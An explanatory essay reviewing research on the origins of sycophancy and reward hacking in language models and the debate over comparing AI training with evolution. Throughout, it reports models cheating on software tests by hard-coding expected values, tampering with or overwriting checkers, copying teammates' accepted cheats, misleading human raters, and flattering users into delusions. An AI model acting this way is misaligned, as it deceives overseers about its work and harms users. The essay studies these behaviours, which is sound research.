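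The teachers' capitulation rates can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-14B capitulated slightly less than Qwen3-4B, but training the student to prefer its answers nearly doubled the student's capitulation rate. The student may partly have learned to respond like a larger model, and larger models often capitulate more. The OLMo 2 pair is evidence against size as the only cause, because the student capitulated more when the preferred answers came from the smaller, more sycophantic teacher.

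Reversing the labels also didn't produce a model that reliably kept its correct answers. Qwen3-0.6B almost never changed its answer when the user only objected, but it switched 59% of the time when the user named a wrong answer. The student that learned to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's answers switched 82% of the time.

Six other training methods that contrast preferred with rejected answers raised capitulation at least as much as OLMo 3's original preference training. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised it from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the increase from the original preference training. So a model can become more likely to capitulate by imitating ordinary answers from other models.

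Tülu 3's original preference training had lowered capitulation from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write the answers, capitulation rose to 27.0%. In these models, the choice of teachers determined whether preference training increased or reduced capitulation.

Checkpoint evidence can therefore mislead in both directions. Flattery that appears during SFT may come from human raters who trained an earlier assistant. Capitulation that appears during preference training may have nothing to do with what people prefer. Blank and colleagues traced OLMo 3's capitulation to its teachers, but they did not trace what made Qwen3-32B capitulate. They tested only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only on factual questions, so praise may not spread in the same way.

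### Why removing the bad examples didn't work

If a few sycophantic examples had caused the increase, a developer could delete them. Blank and colleagues searched for such examples in OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11. In those 11, the preferred and rejected answers both did what the user asked and differed only in quality.

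They then had Claude Sonnet 5 score how much each answer agreed with the user's stated views. Preferred answers agreed 5.9% of the time, compared with 6.4% for rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. The data therefore favoured correcting users, but the student still became more likely to back down. Shapira and colleagues describe a mechanism in which agreeing answers receive higher rewards, but it doesn't easily explain this result.

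Next, the researchers compared each pair with the change that preference training had made inside the network. Removing the 60,000 pairs that best matched this change didn't reduce capitulation. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs by the same method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. The researchers also used a second method to select the 25,000 pairs that seemed most likely to teach a model to capitulate. Training on these pairs raised capitulation by less than three percentage points more than training on 25,000 random pairs did.

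The amount of data mattered much more. Students trained on random samples of the delta-learning pairs capitulated 14.3% of the time after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 31.1% after 75,000. OLMo 3's full preference training, which used more than three times as many pairs, led to about the same rate as the 75,000-pair sample. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so reading the data for flattering answers would not reveal the problem. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar capitulation rates, for instance by having a judge select answers from a large pool of models.

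### A test with older text

To test whether the flattery came from human writing or earlier assistants, a developer could pretrain a model only on text from before chat assistants, then fine-tune one copy on conversations written by people and a second on AI-written conversations about the same topics. If both copies validated users equally often, human writing would be enough to explain the validation. If only the second copy validated users, earlier assistants would be the likely source. The developer could then train the first copy on human raters' choices to see whether those choices alone created the flattery.

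The human-written conversations should also predate chat assistants, since a writer hired today might use one. Even then, people paid to play an assistant follow a company's instructions about tone, so they may be more polite than usual.

Nobody appears to have published this test, or any measurement of sycophancy in a model trained only on historical text. The closest candidate is TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from one collection of library books (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). For fine-tuning, they allowed only answers built from the words of a historical passage and a short list of function words such as "the". The few longer conversations came from sources such as Dickens and parliamentary debates. But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and AI judges helped choose which examples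 to keep, so modern assistants could still have had some influence.

TypewriterLM would be hard to test for abandoning correct answers under pressure, because it gives few correct answers to begin with. It scored 27.9% on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Asking it for advice, or for comments on a poem, would be a better test.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger base model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. Its developers ask how much of what researchers know about language models is about the web. According to the release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, they also provide a modern base model with the same architecture and amount of training computation. Researchers could give both models the same flattery tests, although any difference might come from changing manners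 or from the lack of web forums in the older text.

The chat version of talkie is less suitable. Its developers first fine-tuned it on material from old reference works, including etiquette and letter-writing manuals, which might themselves teach flattery. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage from their report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

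The cutoff for this test only has to come before chat assistants, so the text need not be a century old. TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 was a failure for a model meant to stop at 1913, but it would not matter here. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Comparing a 2021 model with a 2024 model from the same family, after identical fine-tuning on old human-written conversations, would come much closer to isolating the effect of assistant text in the pretraining data.

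## Do models cheat on tests because people do, or because cheating was rewarded?

Flattery in language models is hard to trace to one source, because models can pick it up from human writing, from raters who reward it, and from the output of earlier assistants. Cheating on software tests is easier to trace. A program scores the answer, so raters' preference for agreement doesn't affect the reward, and researchers can change what a model has read about cheating while keeping the reward the same. Their experiments suggest that models have often learned about shortcuts before they are trained on test results, and that this training largely determines how often they use them.

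### How a checker rewards a shortcut

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that counts the prime numbers below a given number. The only test checks that the function returns 25 when given 100. A model that can't work out the method might write a function that always returns 25. The test passes, the model gets full reward, and the training update makes such answers more likely, just as it would for a correct program. Researchers call this reward hacking: earning reward by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Models can also do this by interfering with the checker or changing the problem to an easier one.

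Under the formula for reward with a penalty, training keeps the ratio of shortcuts to correct programs the same, because the checker gives both the same score and training therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, solves the problem in 0.1% and fails in the rest. With a reward of 1 for passing and *β* at 0.1, training takes it to 91% cheating and 9% correct programs. If it had still cheated in 1% of its attempts but solved the problem in 10%, the result would be 9% cheating and 91% correct programs. Whether the same checker produces a model that mostly cheats therefore depends on what the model could do before training.

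### Two explanations

Students pass tests by memorising answers, and programmers under pressure write code that handles only the cases someone will check. Models are trained on such code and on many complaints about it, and they can recognise cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) questioned a model that had learned to cheat during outcome training. It still identified the shortcuts as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

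The opposing view is that training creates something new. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, counts cheating by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as evidence of "alien drives" that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with helpfulness. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this model sometimes passed tests by "directly returning expected test values". One user complained that it apologised when caught and then cheated again where it was harder to spot. But people also apologise and reoffend, so the anecdote doesn't show that the drive is alien.

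Two other facts are better evidence for selection. Cheating grows during outcome training, sometimes from almost no answers to almost all of them, and it takes whatever form the checker fails to catch. Neither fact rules out inheritance, because reward can only strengthen shortcuts that the model tries. To separate inheritance from selection, researchers have to vary one and hold the other fixed.

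### The same reward after different examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic game in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file with its solution and the file that checked it. The reward depended only on whether the check passed, but the researchers also recorded whether the arithmetic was right. When they put eight models straight into outcome training, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at arithmetic.

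The researchers then repeated the outcome training on models they had first fine-tuned on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including roughly 190 (about 1.2%) that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first, but during outcome training most of those that had previously been honest learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, this model's cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

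This is strong evidence that the examples mattered, since the reward was the same in both runs, and that the reward mattered, since the examples alone had almost no visible effect. But neither is always necessary or sufficient. Two models cheated without examples, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed honest even after seeing them.

The examples may also affect which shortcut a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always tampered with the check. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned from reward alone, changed the problem to match a sum it could do. These are different models, so the examples may not be the only reason for the difference.

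The inheritance in this experiment came from another AI system, o4-mini. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so o4-mini may have learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded. A behaviour that looks inherited in one model may have been selected for during its teacher's training, as with flattery copied from earlier assistants.

### Documents that describe cheating

Training on text that contains no examples of cheating can still change how often a model cheats. Hu, Wright and colleagues showed this in a 2025 Anthropic study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated two sets of documents, one about a fictional Claude that often cheats to get reward and one about a Claude that never does. They then continued pretraining several models on one set or the other and gave them office-style tasks with an incentive to cheat.

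| Model | No added documents | Claude cheats | Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model in a separate series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |

Nobody had rewarded these models for cheating, so the text alone changed the rate. Two smaller models in the series each failed to respond to one of the document sets. The documents about a cheating Claude also made the Haiku model reason about maximising reward in 4.5% of its answers, up from 0.1%.

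The study also connects cheating with flattery. After brief training that rewarded only the format of its answers, the Haiku model that had read about a cheating Claude agreed more with users' political views, and the one that had read about an honest Claude agreed less. One explanation is that the models had learned what sort of assistant Claude was supposed to be and behaved accordingly. This is a kind of inheritance, but from a description of AI systems rather than from a human habit.

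The effects were mostly small. The scoring counted fairly mild offences, such as pretentious language in a description of an artwork. Attempts to overwrite a software test, the most serious offence measured, rose only from 0.02% to 0.09%. More realistic post-training removed the increase in overwriting and weakened most of the other effects. The researchers also trained models in a toy environment that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but by the end those that had read about a cheating Claude before SFT pursued reward considerably more often. The documents had apparently left a tendency that the later reward brought out.

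Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that the documents a model has read can also change how quickly it learns to cheat when cheating is rewarded. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with incorrect tests, using prompts that hinted at the available shortcuts. One version of the model had first read about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. It learned to cheat sooner and more reliably than the other version, and nearly every run was cheating after 10 to 15 steps. But in both versions, the runs that learned to cheat ended up doing so almost every time. The documents contained both facts about the shortcuts and approval of them, so the experiment can't show which sped up the learning.

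Approval isn't necessary, however. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues gave four open models documents that described certain shortcuts and called them misaligned. After ordinary instruction tuning and outcome training with a flawed checker, all four models used the shortcuts. Versions given only the documents or only the outcome training rarely passed even the flawed checker, which implies that they rarely cheated successfully. On these hard problems, the models seem to have needed both knowledge of the shortcut and a reward for using it.

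### Following cheating through reinforcement learning

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) records how cheating developed in two small instruction-tuned models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The models wrote programs and could replace the function that tested those programs, though nobody suggested doing so.

Many answers included a replacement test from the first step. Most of these failed because the replacement contained real checks that the model's own program didn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. They then began writing replacement tests that always passed, and these soon dominated. The same three phases appeared in all five repeats with each model.

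Wu and Tang describe the early replacements as failed attempts to cheat. But the models may only have been copying a habit of programmers, who often write a few tests to go with their code. If so, the models inherited a harmless practice, and reward turned it into a way of cheating.

The training method helps to explain the timing. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of outcome training, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt is strengthened or weakened according to its

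advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose one attempt in 16 passes, and it passes by cheating. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, its advantage is about 3.9. If eight honest attempts also pass, the cheat's advantage falls to about 0.9, and each honest attempt has the same advantage. Cheating should therefore grow fastest when honest success is rare. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating, although Llama 3.2 did. When they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, cheating took over sooner in both models.

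Researchers also used pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to find a direction in the network's internal state that distinguished taking an illegitimate shortcut from not taking one. Outcome training barely changed this direction, but cheating answers scored much higher on it than other answers. This suggests that the models had a general concept of a shortcut before outcome training rewarded them for taking one, though it doesn't show that the concept caused the cheating.

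Developers can restrain cheating by raising *β*, the penalty for moving away from the original model, but they lose much of the benefit of training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that discovered a shortcut during reinforcement learning then cheated in 49.8% of its answers. A stronger penalty suppressed the cheating but also kept accuracy within three points of its starting point. Training a model to have a good character first may not be enough either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that models trained this way still learned to cheat when outcome training rewarded it.

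### Why do agents copy a teammate's cheat?

A model's surroundings can also change how often it cheats, without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to treat the test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

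The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the teammate's cheat. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of agents cheated when given this sentence and an empty record. The effect was still very large in a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Cheating rose from 44% with none to 96% with one.

Vaid expected agents to behave like people, who break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. But agents might also infer from the acceptance that the rule doesn't really apply, or simply learn how to pass a test that had defeated them. Several experiments with the same model bear on this:

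| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, with no statement about acceptance | 6% |
| Only the statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| An accepted cheat, presented as a teammate's | 100% |
| The same cheat, presented as the agent's own earlier attempt | 86% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
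| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Conformity can explain only part of this. The agents copied a teammate somewhat more than they copied themselves, but 86% cheated without a teammate's example. A message from the cheater recommending the approach had no effect, as 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 of 84 cheated without it. If the agents were giving in to social pressure, the message would probably have made a difference.

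The evidence that agents inferred they had permission to cheat is stronger. The statement about acceptance raised cheating without giving them an example to copy, and the note about the audit reduced it. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour. Permission isn't the whole explanation either, because a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that had nearly always been rejected, and they may have learned a method from it. Seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test also raised cheating, from 0% to 14%, perhaps because it showed agents that honest work wouldn't pass.

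A model could have learned to infer permission from human writing, from preference training or from being rewarded for passing tests. Vaid used released models with fixed weights and did not compare checkpoints, so the experiment can't show which of these was responsible. Repeating it on an open model's checkpoints might. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Differences in post-training are therefore a plausible cause of the variation between models, but the models also differ in their pretraining. The variation doesn't consistently match which company made the model either. In a similar experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of shortcut in up to 85% of its programs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%.

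### When human raters do the checking

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on a related problem from before outcome training became common. The experiment used a stand-in for human judgment as the reward to train one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After training, they approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more accurate. On one version of the story task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The question-answering model had got better at inventing evidence and at making consistent arguments for wrong answers.

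Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* later found serious flaws in the story experiment. The experiment's code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the preference model was not given the stories at all. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the preference model couldn't recognise one, so it could only reward persuasive arguments.

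When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did this for only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the human study. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference training, but it fits the pattern in Wu and Tang's experiment, where models turned to shortcuts when honest work earned little reward.

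*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the general concern. It reports that RLHF increased both user satisfaction and several kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

### Cheating as evidence of selection

Cheating shows the effect of selection more clearly than flattery does. Shapira and colleagues explain that raters' preference for agreement increases flattery, but the people whose text the model learned from share that preference, so flattery could come from either source. A software test has no such preference. If a model starts returning 25 for every input and this spreads through its answers, it spreads because those answers passed the test and earned reward.

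This kind of selection doesn't require a new drive. Returning the expected value could be a rewarded habit that the model repeats wherever a problem looks familiar. But Khalifa and colleagues found some evidence that models learn something more general than a single trick. They took models trained on the arithmetic game and tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. In the arithmetic game, models had learned to tamper with the check or change the problem, but on HumanEval they copied values from the visible tests.

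Cheating on tests is closer to a newly selected drive than a rise in compliments is, but it has a more ordinary explanation. Users who ask for code usually want it to pass the tests, so a model that cheats may be taking the request too literally rather than pursuing an aim of its own. Models that learn to cheat also sometimes misbehave in unrelated ways. OLMo 3's increased agreement with users' opinions suggests that outcome training can change behaviour that no checker measures, so a reward that doesn't measure flattery may still affect it.

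## Does flattery in language models support the comparison with evolution?

Evolution favoured animals that left descendants, but the animals it produced mostly want other things, such as food, warmth and company. Some researchers expect AI training to similarly produce systems with aims their developers never chose, and they cite flattery as early evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on where the flattery came from, because only some of its possible origins resemble the way animals got their drives.

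### Squirrels, beavers and thumbs-up

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they predict that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Their example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* is the squirrel. A squirrel could store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring, but it would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any squirrel had a brain capable of that. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more often, so the urge spread, and squirrels now hoard nuts because they want to hoard nuts.

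Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, has a similar effect. It strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score, whether or not the developer intended it. Developers wanted assistants that help people, which would mean praising someone only when praise would do them good. But training often rewarded flattery, which Yudkowsky and Soares think gave the models "something like a basic drive or impulse to flatter users". Flattery does the most damage when a user is losing touch with reality.

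They also argue that training data doesn't separate being helpful from getting people to say you are helpful, because both earn the same ratings. They think today's models are learning to do whatever makes people press thumbs-up.

An impulse to flatter differs from a goal of getting thumbs-up because only the goal would lead a model to try something else if compliments stopped working. The animals in the argument behave more like a model with the impulse. Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which beavers plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. A beaver that wanted its pond to stay full would have plugged those leaks too. By the tests used for assistants, the beaver's behavior is close to a rewarded habit, so the argument groups habits with drives and counts sycophancy as evidence for both.

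### Models that can say the behaviour is wrong

*AI-Induced Psychosis*, from the same supplement, collects news reports of people whose delusions chatbots had encouraged. One mechanic began using ChatGPT for troubleshooting and translation, and it told him that he was "the spark bearer" and had brought it to life. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the same models readily agree that nobody should treat a vulnerable person this way. They compare the models to a man called John, who says that flattering people on the edge of psychosis is harmful and then does it to his friends. Yudkowsky and Soares would not want anyone to give John a great deal of power, whatever his reasons are.

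Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that OpenAI was trying to stop the flattery. In April 2025, ChatGPT's system prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". After users complained, OpenAI replaced it with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", but reports of flattery and delusions continued for months. OpenAI later announced that GPT-5 had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% on tests designed to provoke them. Yudkowsky and Soares expected such improvements, but they think patches only hide the problem, because "you don't get what you train for."

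There is a real gap between what the models say and what they do, but it doesn't show where the flattery came from, because every origin would produce it. A model that learned to predict people has read both psychiatric advice and the messages of gushing friends. It continues the advice when someone asks how to treat a person with delusions, but still gushes six hours into an excited conversation about secret truths. Andreas's network similarly wrote contradictory encyclopedia articles for different authors. Rewarding a model for praise could also produce the gap, since the reward need not change the model's opinions about praise. So could a drive to flatter, because a drive can coexist with knowing better, as it does in many smokers.

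The case of Allan Brooks fits the idea that context matters. One chatbot had encouraged Brooks's delusions, and he recovered partly by describing them to a second chatbot, which quickly recognised them as baseless. Journalists at *The New York Times* then found that the second chatbot could also end up encouraging delusions. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a model deep in such a conversation may have trouble accessing its knowledge, or may instead be pursuing "a certain specific breed of user satisfaction" or an upbeat rhythm in the user's replies. They admit that "we can only speculate."

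One reported case is weak evidence against a strong drive for attention. ChatGPT had a hedge fund manager under its influence but did not try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. A system driven to get as much adoring attention as possible might have tried. The evidence is weak because the model may not have been capable of such a plan, or the idea may never have arisen.

### Did anything go wrong when people came to like ice cream?

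Yudkowsky's usual example of a misdirected evolved drive is the taste for ice cream. People evolved a taste for sugar and fat when these came in honey and meat, and that taste now draws them to desserts. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, denies that this is a failure of training. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope writes that evolution produced brain circuits that respond to sugar and fat with reward. When a person eats ice cream, these circuits fire, and the person becomes more likely to eat it again. Anyone who looked at which actions earned reward during that person's life would have predicted this.

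Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that human evolution is not a case of misgeneralization, in which a system learns something in training that leads it astray in a new situation. No one was trained on the savannah and then moved to a modern city. In his view, a prehistoric person and a modern one are two separate training runs, each with its own experiences and rewards.

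Evolution also had little control over what happened within each lifetime, because it could adjust only the genes that set up the brain's learning. Pope estimates that a brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. We should expect a process with so little influence to miss its target. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, so Pope considers learning within a lifetime much more informative about AI training than evolution is.

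Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that Yudkowsky's side accuses of hastening disaster. They argue that "you do get what you train for," because a child will almost certainly grow up to regard lending money at interest as immoral if everyone around them does.

Experiments on flattery only partly support the comparison with evolution. Models do become more agreeable when their raters prefer agreement. But the student models in Blank and colleagues' experiments learned to abandon correct answers from training pairs that contained no clear examples of doing so, and OLMo 3 sided more with users' politics after training that mostly rewarded correct answers to checkable problems. Nobody would have predicted either result by reading the training data. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training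 can have effects its designers didn't foresee, but those effects aren't necessarily drives.

Pope goes further and argues that once we understand the mechanism behind evolution's outcome and see that AI development lacks it, we can learn nothing about AI from evolution. In his analogy, if a company run by "insane space clowns" fits its cars with landmines for hubcaps, other carmakers needn't worry that their cars will explode. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from precedent, since the mechanism behind a precedent rarely carries over exactly. The objection seems fair in general, but it matters less for flattery, because researchers can compare a model's checkpoints instead of making inferences from animals.

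### The wrong reward is still a problem

One commenter on Pope's essay thought the ice cream story made sense and was basically the one Yudkowsky would tell. The disagreement is about its lesson. Pope's is that developers shouldn't reward an AI for doing bad things, though he concedes this is hard with learned reward functions, because developers don't know exactly what those functions reward. The reply in the same discussion was that people will reward bad things anyway, either because they choose a reward that is simple to set up or because they fail to see what else it encourages. If a developer rewards thumbs-up and users give thumbs-up to flattery, as may have happened with GPT-4o, the model has learned exactly the behavior that was rewarded, but users still get flattery.

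RLHF also resembles evolution more closely than Pope's contrast suggests. Evolution produced brain circuits that determine which foods are rewarding, and those circuits now respond to foods that didn't exist when they evolved, such as ice cream. Similarly, developers use a preference model to score the assistant's answers, including answers that no rater has seen. If the preference model has learned that raters usually prefer agreement, it will reward agreement even where they would have objected. The important difference is that developers can read the answers, notice the mistake and retrain the preference model partway through the process, whereas evolution can only change the circuits of later generations.

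Feeding a user's delusions may be a better example of misgeneralization than eating ice cream, because a person keeps learning after trying ice cream, while a deployed assistant's weights are normally fixed. If raters rewarded warmth in short, ordinary conversations and never saw a long one with someone who was becoming deluded, a model that responds to the delusion as warmly as to any other idea is misapplying what it learned. But if the training data included thumbs-up from users in that state, the model was rewarded for the behaviour directly. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the company's data.

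### Breeding as a closer comparison

Developers choose what a model reads, which tasks it practises and what earns reward. Natural selection chose nothing in advance, but the people who bred wolves into dogs chose which animals would mate, judging them by their behaviour around people. Training isn't meant to produce a model that pursues reward in every situation, much as breeding wasn't meant to produce a dog that tries to maximise its descendants in every environment.

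Dogs turned out fairly well by this standard. They produce less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, they release the bonding hormone oxytocin when they see human faces, and many breeds almost never attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, because it adjusts every weight in response to the training examples, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. It is also more flexible than raising a child, since parents can't change what a child's brain finds rewarding.

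Breeding suggests that people can often get the behaviour they select for, but not that they will select wisely. Breeders who selected pugs for flat faces also produced pugs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, a company that wants people to enjoy its assistant may select for flattery, and the fault then lies in what it chose to reward.

Breeding can also create drives. A dog's attachment to its owner is more than a set of tricks, and a dog shut out of a room will look for another way in. Comparing flattering assistants to dogs therefore leaves open whether their flattery is a learned behavior, like sitting on command, or comes from a drive, like a dog's desire for company.

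### What was evolution selecting for?

The argument from evolution usually starts from the claim that evolution trained people only to pass on their genes, yet people now use contraception. One objection is that fitness was never a target the way a training score is. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets 90 of 100 pale moths breed and 60 of 100 dark ones. If each breeding moth has the same number of young, pale moths are 1.5 times as fit. But the breeder was selecting for colour, and fitness only measured how strong that selection was. In nature, the favoured colour can also change. Soot from factories favoured dark moths in English cities, and cleaner air later favoured pale ones.

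On this view, evolution selected people for many separate desires, including sex, children and the survival of those children, and most people still have them. Limiting the number of children isn't new, since some foraging peoples did it by abandoning newborns. People would then have stayed fairly close to what evolution actually selected for, and an AI trained steadily towards one goal might stay even closer to it.

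Defenders of the comparison answer that pale moths spread in nature because they survived and reproduced, so survival and reproduction are more plausibly the target than any particular colour. They also argue that old desires have new consequences, not that people acquired new desires overnight. For example, the taste for sugar that once led people to eat fruit now gives them bad teeth in a city full of sweets.

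The modest claim in this exchange is that a tendency which served its purpose in training may stop serving it elsewhere. Both sides can accept that, and it applies to flattery of any origin, since praise that encourages a nervous student can harm someone with a delusion. The ambitious claim is that behaviour will depart so far from its original purpose that nobody would recognise the connection. That requires a drive that leaves the method open, as curiosity and the fear of death do. People felt both for thousands of years before those feelings helped to eradicate smallpox. The urge to blink could hardly lead to such a change, because it specifies what to do. A habit of saying "brilliant" doesn't support the ambitious claim either, because it doesn't lead to new methods.

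### Matching each kind of flattery to the comparison

| Kind of flattery | Where selection took place | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited flattery | Among people, through evolution and culture | A film of a squirrel hiding nuts |
| Rewarded habit | In training, which rewarded the flattery itself | A person who learns to like ice cream |
| Newly selected drive | In training, which rewarded what the drive led to | Evolution giving people a taste for sugar |

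Inherited flattery has an evolutionary history in humans. People who cared what their neighbours thought of them probably fared better than people who didn't, and parents taught their children to be polite. The model copies the resulting behaviour from human text without having faced the pressures that produced it. Pretraining rewarded accurate prediction, which includes predicting what flatterers write. Developers who wanted a frank assistant may be disappointed, but pretraining never rewarded frankness, so inherited flattery is poor evidence that training produces something other than what it rewards.

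If training rewarded flattery, then the flattery shows that someone chose the reward badly. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about whether companies can specify what they want, but it is equally consistent with Pope's account of how learning works. It does not support the idea that training a model for one thing gives it an inner aim at something else.

Only a newly selected drive matches the evolved drives in the argument. Evolution favoured people who got enough calories and left them with a drive to seek sweetness, which they could pursue in ways their ancestors never had, such as refining sugar and making ice cream. Training would have done something comparable if it had favoured helpful answers and left the model with a drive to seek approval, which it could pursue in ways no rater had rewarded.

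Even this match is imperfect, because preference training rewards approval itself. A model that wanted approval would want something very close to what it was selected for, like an animal that wanted descendants for their own sake, which evolution mostly did not produce. A model that wanted the user to reply in an upbeat rhythm, as Yudkowsky and Soares speculate, would be much closer to a person who wants sugar.

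The reason squirrels acquired an instinct also doesn't carry over well to language models. Squirrels hoard without a plan because their ancestors couldn't have understood one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that evolution couldn't make people aim for genetic fitness because nobody had that concept until recently, whereas a language model learns what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean in pretraining, before developers reward it for either. That makes such concepts more likely to shape the model's aims. But pretraining also teaches the model what approval is and how people win it. With all these concepts available, the model doesn't need a blind instinct, and which ones training strengthens will depend largely on what raters reward.

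In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question of whether human text makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts with "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They think a concept such as kindness might play some part in what drives the AI, but that this would help only if the AI cared about it in exactly the right way. Flattery illustrates their worry fairly well, because it is close to kindness but can still do harm.

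### Is the behaviour too strange to be human?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when AI systems misbehave, they usually don't do it the way a person would, and they describe a chatbot as "a pleasant mask attached to an ocean of inhuman thought". Barnett and colleagues reply that every failure Yudkowsky and Soares list, including sycophancy, is "distinctly human, not alien". They give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which they say was copying a real person when it called itself "MechaHitler".

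There are plenty of human precedents for flattery and for encouraging delusions. Fortune-tellers tell clients that they have a special destiny, and followers of a self-declared prophet confirm the prophecy every day. A model could have learned these roles from text. It is harder to find a person who would tell thousands of strangers that they are geniuses, gain nothing by it, and explain on request why the flattery is wrong. But many people wrote the training text, and a model that switches between their roles can behave unlike any one person even if it learned every role from human writing.

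Reward can also make a rare human manner strange by making it common. If one reply in 1,000 were as breathless as the worst ChatGPT transcripts, and such replies scored one unit more than any others, then by the formula for reward with a penalty, training with *β* at 0.1 would make 96% of replies breathless. Most people have met somebody who talks like that, but not somebody who talks like that to everyone. Reward can produce this behavior without an alien drive.

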